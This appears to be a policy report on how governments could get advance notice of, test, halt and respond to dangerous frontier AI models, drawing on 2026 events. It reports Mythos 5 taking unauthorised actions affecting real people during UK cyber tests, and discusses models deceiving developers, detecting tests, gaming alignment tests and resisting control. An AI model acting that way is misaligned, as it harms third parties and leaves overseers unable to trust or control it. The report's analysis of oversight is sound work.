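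Some Anthropic employees had asked whether the company should go further and stop training better frontier models even if competitors carried on. Jasmine Sun reported in the *New York Times*, as quoted by Hashim and colleagues, that chief executive Dario Amodei rejected the idea and said the company could pace itself without hurting itself.

### Anthropic sells shares

Anthropic went public in the same weeks at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. It had filed on 26 October, ten days before METR's report, so the report did not prompt the offering.

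For investors, the faster progress that METR estimated might bring Anthropic better products and more revenue, but it also made limits on its main business more likely. The size of the offering suggests that fear of regulation did not keep many buyers away. Even so, Hashim and colleagues report that investors in the wider market remained nervous about AI shares after the offering.

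## Advance notice, official briefings and testing before release

In most of the 2026 cases, someone in government knew about the model before the public did. Anthropic briefed American officials on Mythos Preview no later than March, and OpenAI told the White House in August that it was delaying Astra. But the companies decided whom to tell, when, and how much to say. Laws and agreed procedures could make early warning depend less on their goodwill, although no arrangement would give warning of every shock. A warning about ChatGPT's abilities would probably have alarmed nobody, because the surprise was its popularity.

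### What developers must already report

The EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model passes 10²⁵ operations in training, or once it becomes clear that the model will. Developers plan the computing for a large training run in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends. California and New York mostly ask for reports after something has gone wrong.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Could it cover an unreleased model? |
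|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training passes 10²⁵ operations | Two weeks | Yes, if the developer plans to put it on the EU market |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, but only after an incident |
| California's SB 53 | The developer assesses catastrophic risks from its own use of a model | Usually every three months | Yes |
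| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Probably, but only after an incident |

New York's law will apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. A similar Illinois law also takes effect in January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An annual audit may uncover weak procedures, but it would rarely fall in the few weeks between a discovery and an announcement.

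Officials would have learned little about Mythos Preview from any of these rules. An EU notice would have covered how much computing power Anthropic used, not how well the model could hack, and Anthropic could have argued that it owed no notice for a model it was keeping off the EU market. Finding thousands of software flaws is not a "critical safety incident" in California, where the term mostly means deaths, injuries or harm on a catastrophic scale. The quarterly summaries are more relevant, because Anthropic was using the model internally for weeks before announcing it. But a quarterly schedule can easily miss a period that short, and a summary doesn't let anyone test the model.

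Even the break-ins of summer 2026 may fall outside California's definition, because nobody is known to have suffered physical harm. The definition does include a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, but lawyers could argue at length about whether a particular case qualifies.

### Reporting a dangerous ability before anyone misuses it

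A better fit for Mythos is a scheme that O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed almost two years earlier. A dual-use capability here is one that could seriously threaten public safety, though it may also help defenders. The scheme borrows from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw usually reports it privately so that the software's maker can fix it before criminals learn of it. It would work as follows:

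1. A "finder" sees evidence of a dangerous ability. This could be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, ideally an office in the US government that Congress has chosen for the job.
3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes important ones to "defenders", such as government agencies, other AI companies and cloud providers.
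4. An agency chosen beforehand leads the response. For hacking this would be CISA.
5. The defenders check the evidence and prepare. They might repair software, have similar models tested or ask the developer to guard its weights more closely.
6. The public learns of the ability after the defenders have had as much time as possible.

In one of the paper's two worked examples, a company discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which tells CISA, which verifies the result. Something similar happened in spring 2026, but without the verification. Anthropic briefed CISA, but the agency still had no access to Mythos two weeks after the announcement. If the government had agreed beforehand that CISA would lead, the agency could have started checking the model in March and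 helping power companies and small banks prepare. The clearinghouse that Trump ordered in June fills part of the gap, but it collects reports of software flaws, not of new model abilities.

The scheme might also have improved the handling of Fable 5. With a coordinator, Amazon's report on the model's safeguards would have gone to people whose job was to judge it, instead of reaching the Treasury secretary through a call from Amazon's chief executive. Those people could have asked CAISI whether weaker models gave the same answers before the Commerce Department drafted a letter.

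Deciding what to report would be harder. Many of the 66 experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies afraid of penalties might then overwhelm the coordinator by reporting everything, or hold reports back because they were unsure of their legal protection. Unlike a software flaw, a dangerous capability cannot be eliminated with a patch, because other developers will probably reach it too. Disclosure therefore mainly gives others time to prepare.

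How much time advance notice gives defenders depends on secrecy. O'Brien and colleagues say that defenders can get ahead only if hostile groups don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. The leak of 27 March weakened the secrecy around Mythos within weeks of the first briefings, but the restricted release still kept the model itself away from most attackers.

### A procedure for warning companies

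Agencies also need a way to pass a warning on to the companies at risk. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ovais Rehman Shah proposes that the Treasury, the bank regulators and CISA agree on guidance before they hold another meeting like the one with bank chiefs in April.

The guidance would first say that agencies should call a meeting when three conditions are met: a credible technical assessment shows that a model is far better than its predecessors at finding or exploiting flaws, there is evidence that it has done so in software the supervised companies use, and the regulators' normal channels are inadequate. These conditions would not be binding, so agencies could still call a meeting in other circumstances or decide against one. The meeting would include major energy and healthcare organisations as well as the most important banks, and each chief executive would have to attend in person.

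Afterwards, the agencies would send a confidential written summary to everyone who attended, by a set deadline. Each company would pass the summary to the board committee responsible for risk, record its response and include the warning in its regular assessments of cyber risk.

Officials may have good reasons to avoid a written record. A court can order its disclosure, companies may treat it as a precedent, and it can limit regulators' freedom to act later. Shah replies that the regulators had already lost much of that freedom at the April meeting. The chief executives left knowing they had received an important warning, and their lawyers had to work out what it required without the agencies' help.

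This is a good answer about the companies, but it doesn't fully deal with how officials will behave. An official who expects lawyers to read the summary may say less at the meeting, or telephone the banks instead. Waiting until an emergency to settle the rules has drawbacks too. Shah points to the security directives that American regulators issued after the 2021 ransomware attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline and had to keep revising for two years.

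Under this procedure, the April meeting could have happened in March and included power companies and hospitals. The conditions could also have discouraged an overreaction to Fable 5, because Anthropic found that weaker models could match Amazon's results. But the conditions concern only hacking, so they would not have helped officials decide how to respond to METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research.

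### Which allies to tell

A government that learns of a dangerous ability also has to decide which other governments to tell. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, or individual allies. For weapons risks, they also mention the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls related to chemical and biological weapons.

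The Five Eyes would be a convenient group to notify early about a model like Mythos, since its members already share secrets, but it includes no EU country. Banks in Frankfurt and New York use much of the same software, so a flaw in it endangers both. However, each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Governments could reduce this risk by telling many countries which software to repair and how urgently, but telling only a few how the model attacks it.

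The EU and the British banks found that being told about a model is much less useful than being able to test it. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes that countries agree on compatible tests and accept each other's results where the methods are equivalent. This would have helped the Commission in April, when AISI had tested Mythos and the Commission could not. Sharing results would help less if allies distrusted the tester or needed to search their own systems for flaws.

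If the US government told only its allies about a powerful new hacking ability, the Chinese government might suspect that the US planned to use it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the US government could give a credible signal that it won't turn an ability into a weapon. They compare this to the annual reports that countries submit under the treaty banning biological weapons. Such reassurance is hard to give about hacking, because intelligence agencies do it routinely and rarely admit it.

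### How long a test takes

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing. Voluntary access can evidently end even after years of cooperation. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer could avoid it by releasing the model only in other countries, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos only outside the EU.

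Even willing developers often leave testers little time. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its June release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, with ordinary access over the internet and a little extra information from Anthropic. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR thought the model probably could not take over research projects lasting several weeks, but could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR said a more confident answer would need more time, tests and information from the company.

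Running a test usually takes much less time than building one. AISI's "Zero Energy" network took five months to build, but the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. The 30-day maximum in Trump's June order therefore gives testers enough time to run existing tests, but not to design one for an ability nobody anticipated. A rough description of the model several months before release might help them more than a few extra weeks with the finished version.

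Rare misbehaviour needs many repetitions. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in $n$ runs is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that it will not appear in 100 runs. About 300 runs would reduce that chance to 5%. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra attack on "Zero Energy" cost $168, so 300 runs at that price would cost about $50,000. That is cheap for a government, and testers can do many runs at once. However, the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, which may not be true if it can tell it is being tested.

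### What METR could not establish about Anthropic

More access does not guarantee a clear answer. On 20 October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that this conclusion was right.

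They reached that view mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They found the evidence on safeguards and training much less convincing, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also unsure whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reassurance based on a model's limits can stop being valid when the next model arrives, so an annual review would not be enough for a company that releases several models a year.

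The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models or company records. But that version included examples missing from the public one, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Officials who read only what companies publish could therefore be too confident in that kind of monitoring. Anthropic could have redacted parts of the review or vetoed it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

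METR (2026) had already reached a similar result in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models would automate research. METR accepted the company's conclusion that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence did not establish it.

METR had seen much more in other reviews. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their best internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. That review ended on 16 March, three weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A government body with similar access might have noticed a model like Mythos before its developer arranged a briefing.

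Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for the November study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether important findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything would not have settled the question.

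In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and office space. According to the Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. These terms are a major improvement on those of the October review, but Anthropic offered them voluntarily and could presumably withdraw them.

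Laws could make such access compulsory, and government testers could read commercial secrets without revealing them to competitors. But neither would give testers the scientific methods they lack. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra also notes that companies seldom make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to disprove. Testers can measure hacking ability much more reliably because they can see whether a model takes over a network.

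### Keeping a tested model contained

Government testing creates a risk that the model will be stolen and a risk that the developer will learn about secret tests. Testers can avoid holding a copy of the model by using it on the developer's servers, as METR did with Mythos 5, but they then depend on the company and may reveal their tests to it. Agencies that want to use classified information in a test have a strong reason to run the model on their own secure computers, but must then protect its weights from foreign spies.

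The second risk is that the model may attack something outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was standard in its hacking tests at the time, and was using the model without the safeguards Anthropic puts on models for general release. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer gives models internet access in these tests.

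Testers usually need to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, so government testing can make a model temporarily more dangerous than the version customers will get. A law that required many agencies to run their own tests would multiply this risk. It would be safer for a few well-equipped laboratories to run the tests and share the results.

### Who should be able to stop a release?

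People debating mandatory testing often confuse three policies. A testing requirement makes a company submit its model for testing, but lets the company release it even if the results are bad. A power to halt releases lets officials or a court block the release of a particular model. Licensing forbids any release until officials approve it.

On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for mandatory testing and a power to halt releases. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that Smith wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027. Government tests would apply only at the "true frontier". Smith also wants to bar private companies from building AI applications designed to break encryption and from letting AI improve itself autonomously with unlimited computing power.

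In its white paper, Microsoft proposes a law that would give officials several options between doing nothing and a ban, so that they would not have to improvise as they did with Fable 5. They could first ask for more information, tests or safeguards, then restrict a developer's computing power or put the technology under stronger public control. Microsoft has a commercial interest in whom the law covers. A rule for the "true frontier" might apply to Anthropic and Google but not to Microsoft's own models, although it would also affect OpenAI, in which Microsoft has invested heavily.

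Anthropic had been circulating a much more cautious bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

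In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that it would be clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. He also relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the bill would make it enormously hard for the government to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company could have handled the bill better, but he defended its record and listed decisions that had cost it money, including delaying Mythos.

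In June, Amodei had supported a government power to block releases, so the high bar looks like a retreat. It may also reflect what happened later that month. Under the leaked bill, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its evidence against Fable 5 in court, and judging by the public record, it would probably have lost. That requirement is a valuable protection against arbitrary or political decisions. But the word "imminent" is a problem, because tests before release are meant to catch dangers early. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon next year might pose a catastrophic risk that is not imminent.

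METR's reviews give opponents of licensing a good argument. If experts with unusually good access can't say how safe a model is, an official with a 30-day deadline probably can't either. The official might approve dangerous models or delay harmless ones, and an approval could give the public false confidence. Delay also keeps better tools from defenders, as security companies complained in June. A government that must approve every release can also quietly punish a company it dislikes.

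But the same uncertainty is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to a company that has spent billions on the model and is racing its competitors. The case for compulsory testing is stronger than that for licensing, because a test produces useful information even when nobody blocks the model. The power to halt a model could then be limited to short suspensions, with published reasons and quick court review. Officials could act on a serious test result without proving that disaster was imminent, and a company in Anthropic's position in June could appeal.

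### Why notice fails for a foreign open-weight model

DeepSeek-R1 would have escaped almost all of these arrangements. Training V3, the model it was built on, took about a third of the computation that triggers notice in the EU and about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ operations at which California's law applies. Even if the model had passed those thresholds, an American or European regulator would have had little power over a company in China, as Italy's privacy regulator found.

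R1's release also gave defenders no head start, because attackers could download the model on the same day. By then it would have been too late to halt the release or test the model first. Constantin reports that Microsoft's proposal exempts open-weight models from government testing to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet. The exemption would also cover open-weight models at the frontier, where testing before release matters most because nobody can recall the model afterwards.

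Officials can still learn from what foreign developers publish. Almost four weeks before R1 appeared, DeepSeek's paper on V3 showed how little computing the company needed. Tests of American models can also serve as a warning. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek lagged by eight months. If that lag also applies to hacking, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear around December 2026, giving defenders roughly eight months from the April announcement to repair their software.

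## Emergency plans, exercises and expert staff

When Anthropic briefed the US cybersecurity agency CISA about Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the government had no published plan for responding to a dangerous new AI ability, and CISA had lost about a third of its staff. This limited what the agency could do with the early warning.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) defines preparedness as the ability to detect and prepare for urgent national security threats from AI. The paper borrows from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also can't know exactly what will happen or when.

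### What a plan has to settle

| Part of the plan | What it settles | What happened without it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What evidence starts the response | Officials forced Fable 5 offline without a published danger threshold |
| Lead agency | Who takes charge and who assists | The Treasury warned the banks about Mythos, while CISA waited for access |
| Legal powers | What officials may order, for how long, and who reviews it | The Commerce Department used export rules that may not cover online use of a model |
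| Contacts | Whom to call at AI companies, at threatened companies and abroad | Amazon's report on Fable 5 reached the Treasury secretary through Amazon's chief executive |
| Public message | Who speaks, and what people should do | A cabinet member blamed AI for a run of outages on hearsay |

The trigger is probably the hardest part of an emergency plan to write. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control, should trigger an emergency response.

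A plan also needs several levels of response, so that officials can do something between issuing a statement and shutting down a network. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes three levels for accidents and three for AI systems that resist control. An accident, such as trading agents driving each other into a spiral, stops once someone breaks the connection. Automatic circuit breakers, like the trading halts on stock exchanges, suit accidents, and governments could introduce them now with little political difficulty. An AI system that resists control can adapt, so officials would have to escalate deliberately, from isolating particular systems to cutting off networks and computing power and, in the worst case, electricity. They would also have to remove the threat before restoring services.

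The framework leaves out how to detect an incident and verify that it is real, the steps that gave officials the most trouble in 2026.

### What governments have published

China has done the most written planning for AI emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and The Strategist, an Australian commentary site, calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level. A Chinese standards committee added a guide for generative AI services that September. The guide has four severity levels and divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery phases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

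But most of the guide is instructions for companies. Zhang and colleagues say China's existing measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They want developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures they will take if a model passes a danger threshold, which would supply the missing trigger.

Six days before President Biden left office, CISA (2025) released a US playbook for sharing information about AI-related security incidents and flaws. CISA had refined it through two exercises hosted by Microsoft and the AI company Scale AI. The playbook is voluntary and describes what the agency will do with the information it receives. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, officials were to build AI into the government's wider incident-response practices. Ten months later, staff from NIST and CAISI were still "sketching the problem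 space", according to the presentation *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). The Future Society, a non-profit, says no federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

The UK government's general crisis manual, *The Amber Book* (2025), sets out roles and responsibilities in any national emergency. The government's preparations for AI are less clear. In February 2026, the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the National Risk Register treats AI as a "chronic risk", a category for medium- and long-term challenges, while the science department's own register includes loss of control (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). When asked how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control, another minister cited AISI's work and a research fund of up to £27 million, but named no plan or lead department (Narayan (2026),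 in *Artificial Intelligence*).

Britain may also lack the legal powers to respond. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, which found that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis".

Chatham House suggests extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis coordination to financial shocks caused by AI, which would not require a new treaty. Microsoft wants each country to name a contact point and take part in cross-border exercises.

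### What players chose in simulated crises

According to Girven, the research organisation RAND had run 52 role-playing sessions by October 2025, using nine scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly, AI that matches people at all intellectual work. Each session lasts two hours. Players usually act as the president's senior security advisers and face a crisis that changes halfway through.

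The "Two Moonshots" scenario comes closest to a surprise announcement. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which players first learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and then that a leading American company said it had reached AGI and was asking for government support. Players had to decide whether to believe both claims, and they often recommended investment and looser energy rules. Those most afraid of falling behind China wanted to speed up American development, while those more worried about safety would have given up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Players also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first developer a lasting advantage.

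Many players favoured investment before anyone had verified the company's claim, but the scenario encouraged that answer because the company had asked for support.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of the game "Robot Insurgency", held in 2025 with 50 players. In the scenario, hackers of unknown origin took over vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, and 26 people died in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

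In the first half, the players wanted to prepare for a wider conflict if China was responsible, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if a rogue AI was. A government could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. In the second half, they wanted to attack the AI agents but didn't know how. Some thought the public should destroy dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment the country needed.

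The players asked for a detailed response plan, a way to analyse AI models quickly, backup systems and a private channel to Beijing. In September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents.

RAND Europe, AISI and the Canadian institute Mila held three more exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe how 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The government had funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second half, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, so pressure on the first developer was no longer enough.

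The officials had no agreed trigger, so they spent time debating whether they faced a crisis. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. They found practical advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad warning or silence.

### How much the exercises prove

These exercises are better evidence of what officials feel they lack than of what would work. None of them compared a group that had a plan with a group that had none, although Smith and colleagues intend to give future players some of the capabilities that earlier players wanted.

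The choice of players also matters. Analysts made up 33 of the 50 players in "Robot Insurgency", and one session had no current or former senior officials. RAND invited many of them because they already worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, so they may have taken the scenario more seriously than a typical cabinet would.

The organisers are not neutral about preparation either. One conclusion of the European exercises, which AISI helped design, was that governments need independent experts to evaluate AI. RAND's funders include people and foundations concerned about AI risk, though RAND says donors do not influence its findings.

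Some accounts of exercises are hard to check. In a July 2026 exercise, members of the US House of Representatives defended transport networks against an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that the agent disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days, then moved on to logistics software that the members had left unprotected. Defense One (2026) reports that journalists had to leave the room so that the players could speak freely.

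Real events have since supported two of the findings. In 2026, governments argued over what counted as an emergency and depended on developers for information, much as the players had.

### Fewer people to act on a warning

The United States reduced its capacity to respond shortly before it needed more. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published in June 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that CISA lost almost a third of its workforce in 2025 and that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its bank supervision staff by 30%. Warren opposes the administration, but the figures come from press reports. The cuts matter because CISA scans banks' internet-facing systems for flaws, and examiners check whether banks fix them.

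In July 2026, the US cyber agency CISA admitted that it had "missed" an opportunity by not writing a response plan before its own security incident, according to *US cyber agency CISA had to build its incident playbook* (Kamal, 2026).

Britain, meanwhile, had expanded AISI from a taskforce with an initial £100 million in funding into an institute with more than 100 technical staff. The comparison is rough, because CISA is still much larger and does a different job. AISI can establish that a model is dangerous, but it doesn't repair a hospital's computers. If a government funds testers while cutting responders, its warnings will be more reliable but it will be less able to act on them.

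Hiring AI specialists will not be easy. Players in RAND's exercises noted that most work for private companies, and suggested partnerships that would let officials borrow them in a crisis. Borrowed specialists would need conflict-of-interest rules, since they might have to judge their own employer's model.

### More flaws than anyone could patch

The surge in software flaws after Mythos tested whether organisations could act on warnings. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reported that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of them, or about 1,400. That share had barely changed, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled.

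Large companies could fix flaws faster, but smaller maintainers often could not. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any full year before 2026, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, a fix rate of about 4%. The true rate may be higher if fixes are added to the ledger late.

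A patch does little until users install it. Suppose a hospital can test and install 50 patches a month and usually receives 40. If the number it receives doubles to 80, the backlog grows by 30 a month and reaches 180 after six months. If attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws, they would exploit two or three of those 180. Finding and fixing those few first would protect the hospital more than rushing through the whole backlog. An earlier warning would not help much unless it also identified the urgent flaws.

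Rushing also carries risks. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

The NSA's classified internal network failed on 17 November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the patching of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The agency closed its campus to most employees that evening and staggered their return the next day. A source quoted in Matishak (2026), *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, said classified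 work continued unimpeded. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the network appeared to be working again by 20 November.

This outage shows that patching can disable even a well-staffed agency, but it only suggests that the flood of AI-found flaws was responsible. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that banks also linked their problems to hurried repairs of AI-found flaws. However, Matishak notes that it was unknown whether AI or a person had found the PHP flaw.

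Official messages were also confused. The day before Clayton spoke, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that he had "talked to one guy in the tech industry" who blamed AI for the outages. Tangermann (2026) reports in *The NSA's Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information* that Microsoft and the aviation regulator denied that AI had caused their outages. A plan that named one spokesperson might have prevented this confusion if cabinet members had followed it.

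### Could a plan make officials overreact?

Developers benefit when people believe their models are extraordinarily powerful. If a company's announcement could set off a national emergency plan, the company would get free publicity, and perhaps public money or restrictions on its rivals. Officials who have an emergency power may also be more inclined to use it. This is a serious objection to such plans, because even sincere warnings can be exaggerated, and many security specialists thought officials had overreacted to Mythos.

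Fable 5 was hurriedly shut down in June even though there was no plan. Agreed triggers and independent tests would probably have slowed that decision. They also make it easier for officials to do nothing, because officials can point to a threshold the model did not reach.

Thresholds reduce the problem but don't remove it, because they can become outdated within months, and officials will start to ignore a threshold that every new model passes. The best protection is to match the response to the evidence. A company's claim could be enough to start tests and alert the lead agency, which does little harm if the claim proves false. An order to shut down a model should require a confirmed test result or actual harm, and should expire unless officials renew it.

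This works best for hacking ability, which testers can measure fairly reliably. A claim that AI is speeding up AI research is much harder to test, as METR found at Anthropic. For such a claim, a plan could reasonably require companies to hand over records for outside experts to examine, but the evidence would rarely be clear enough to justify a shutdown.
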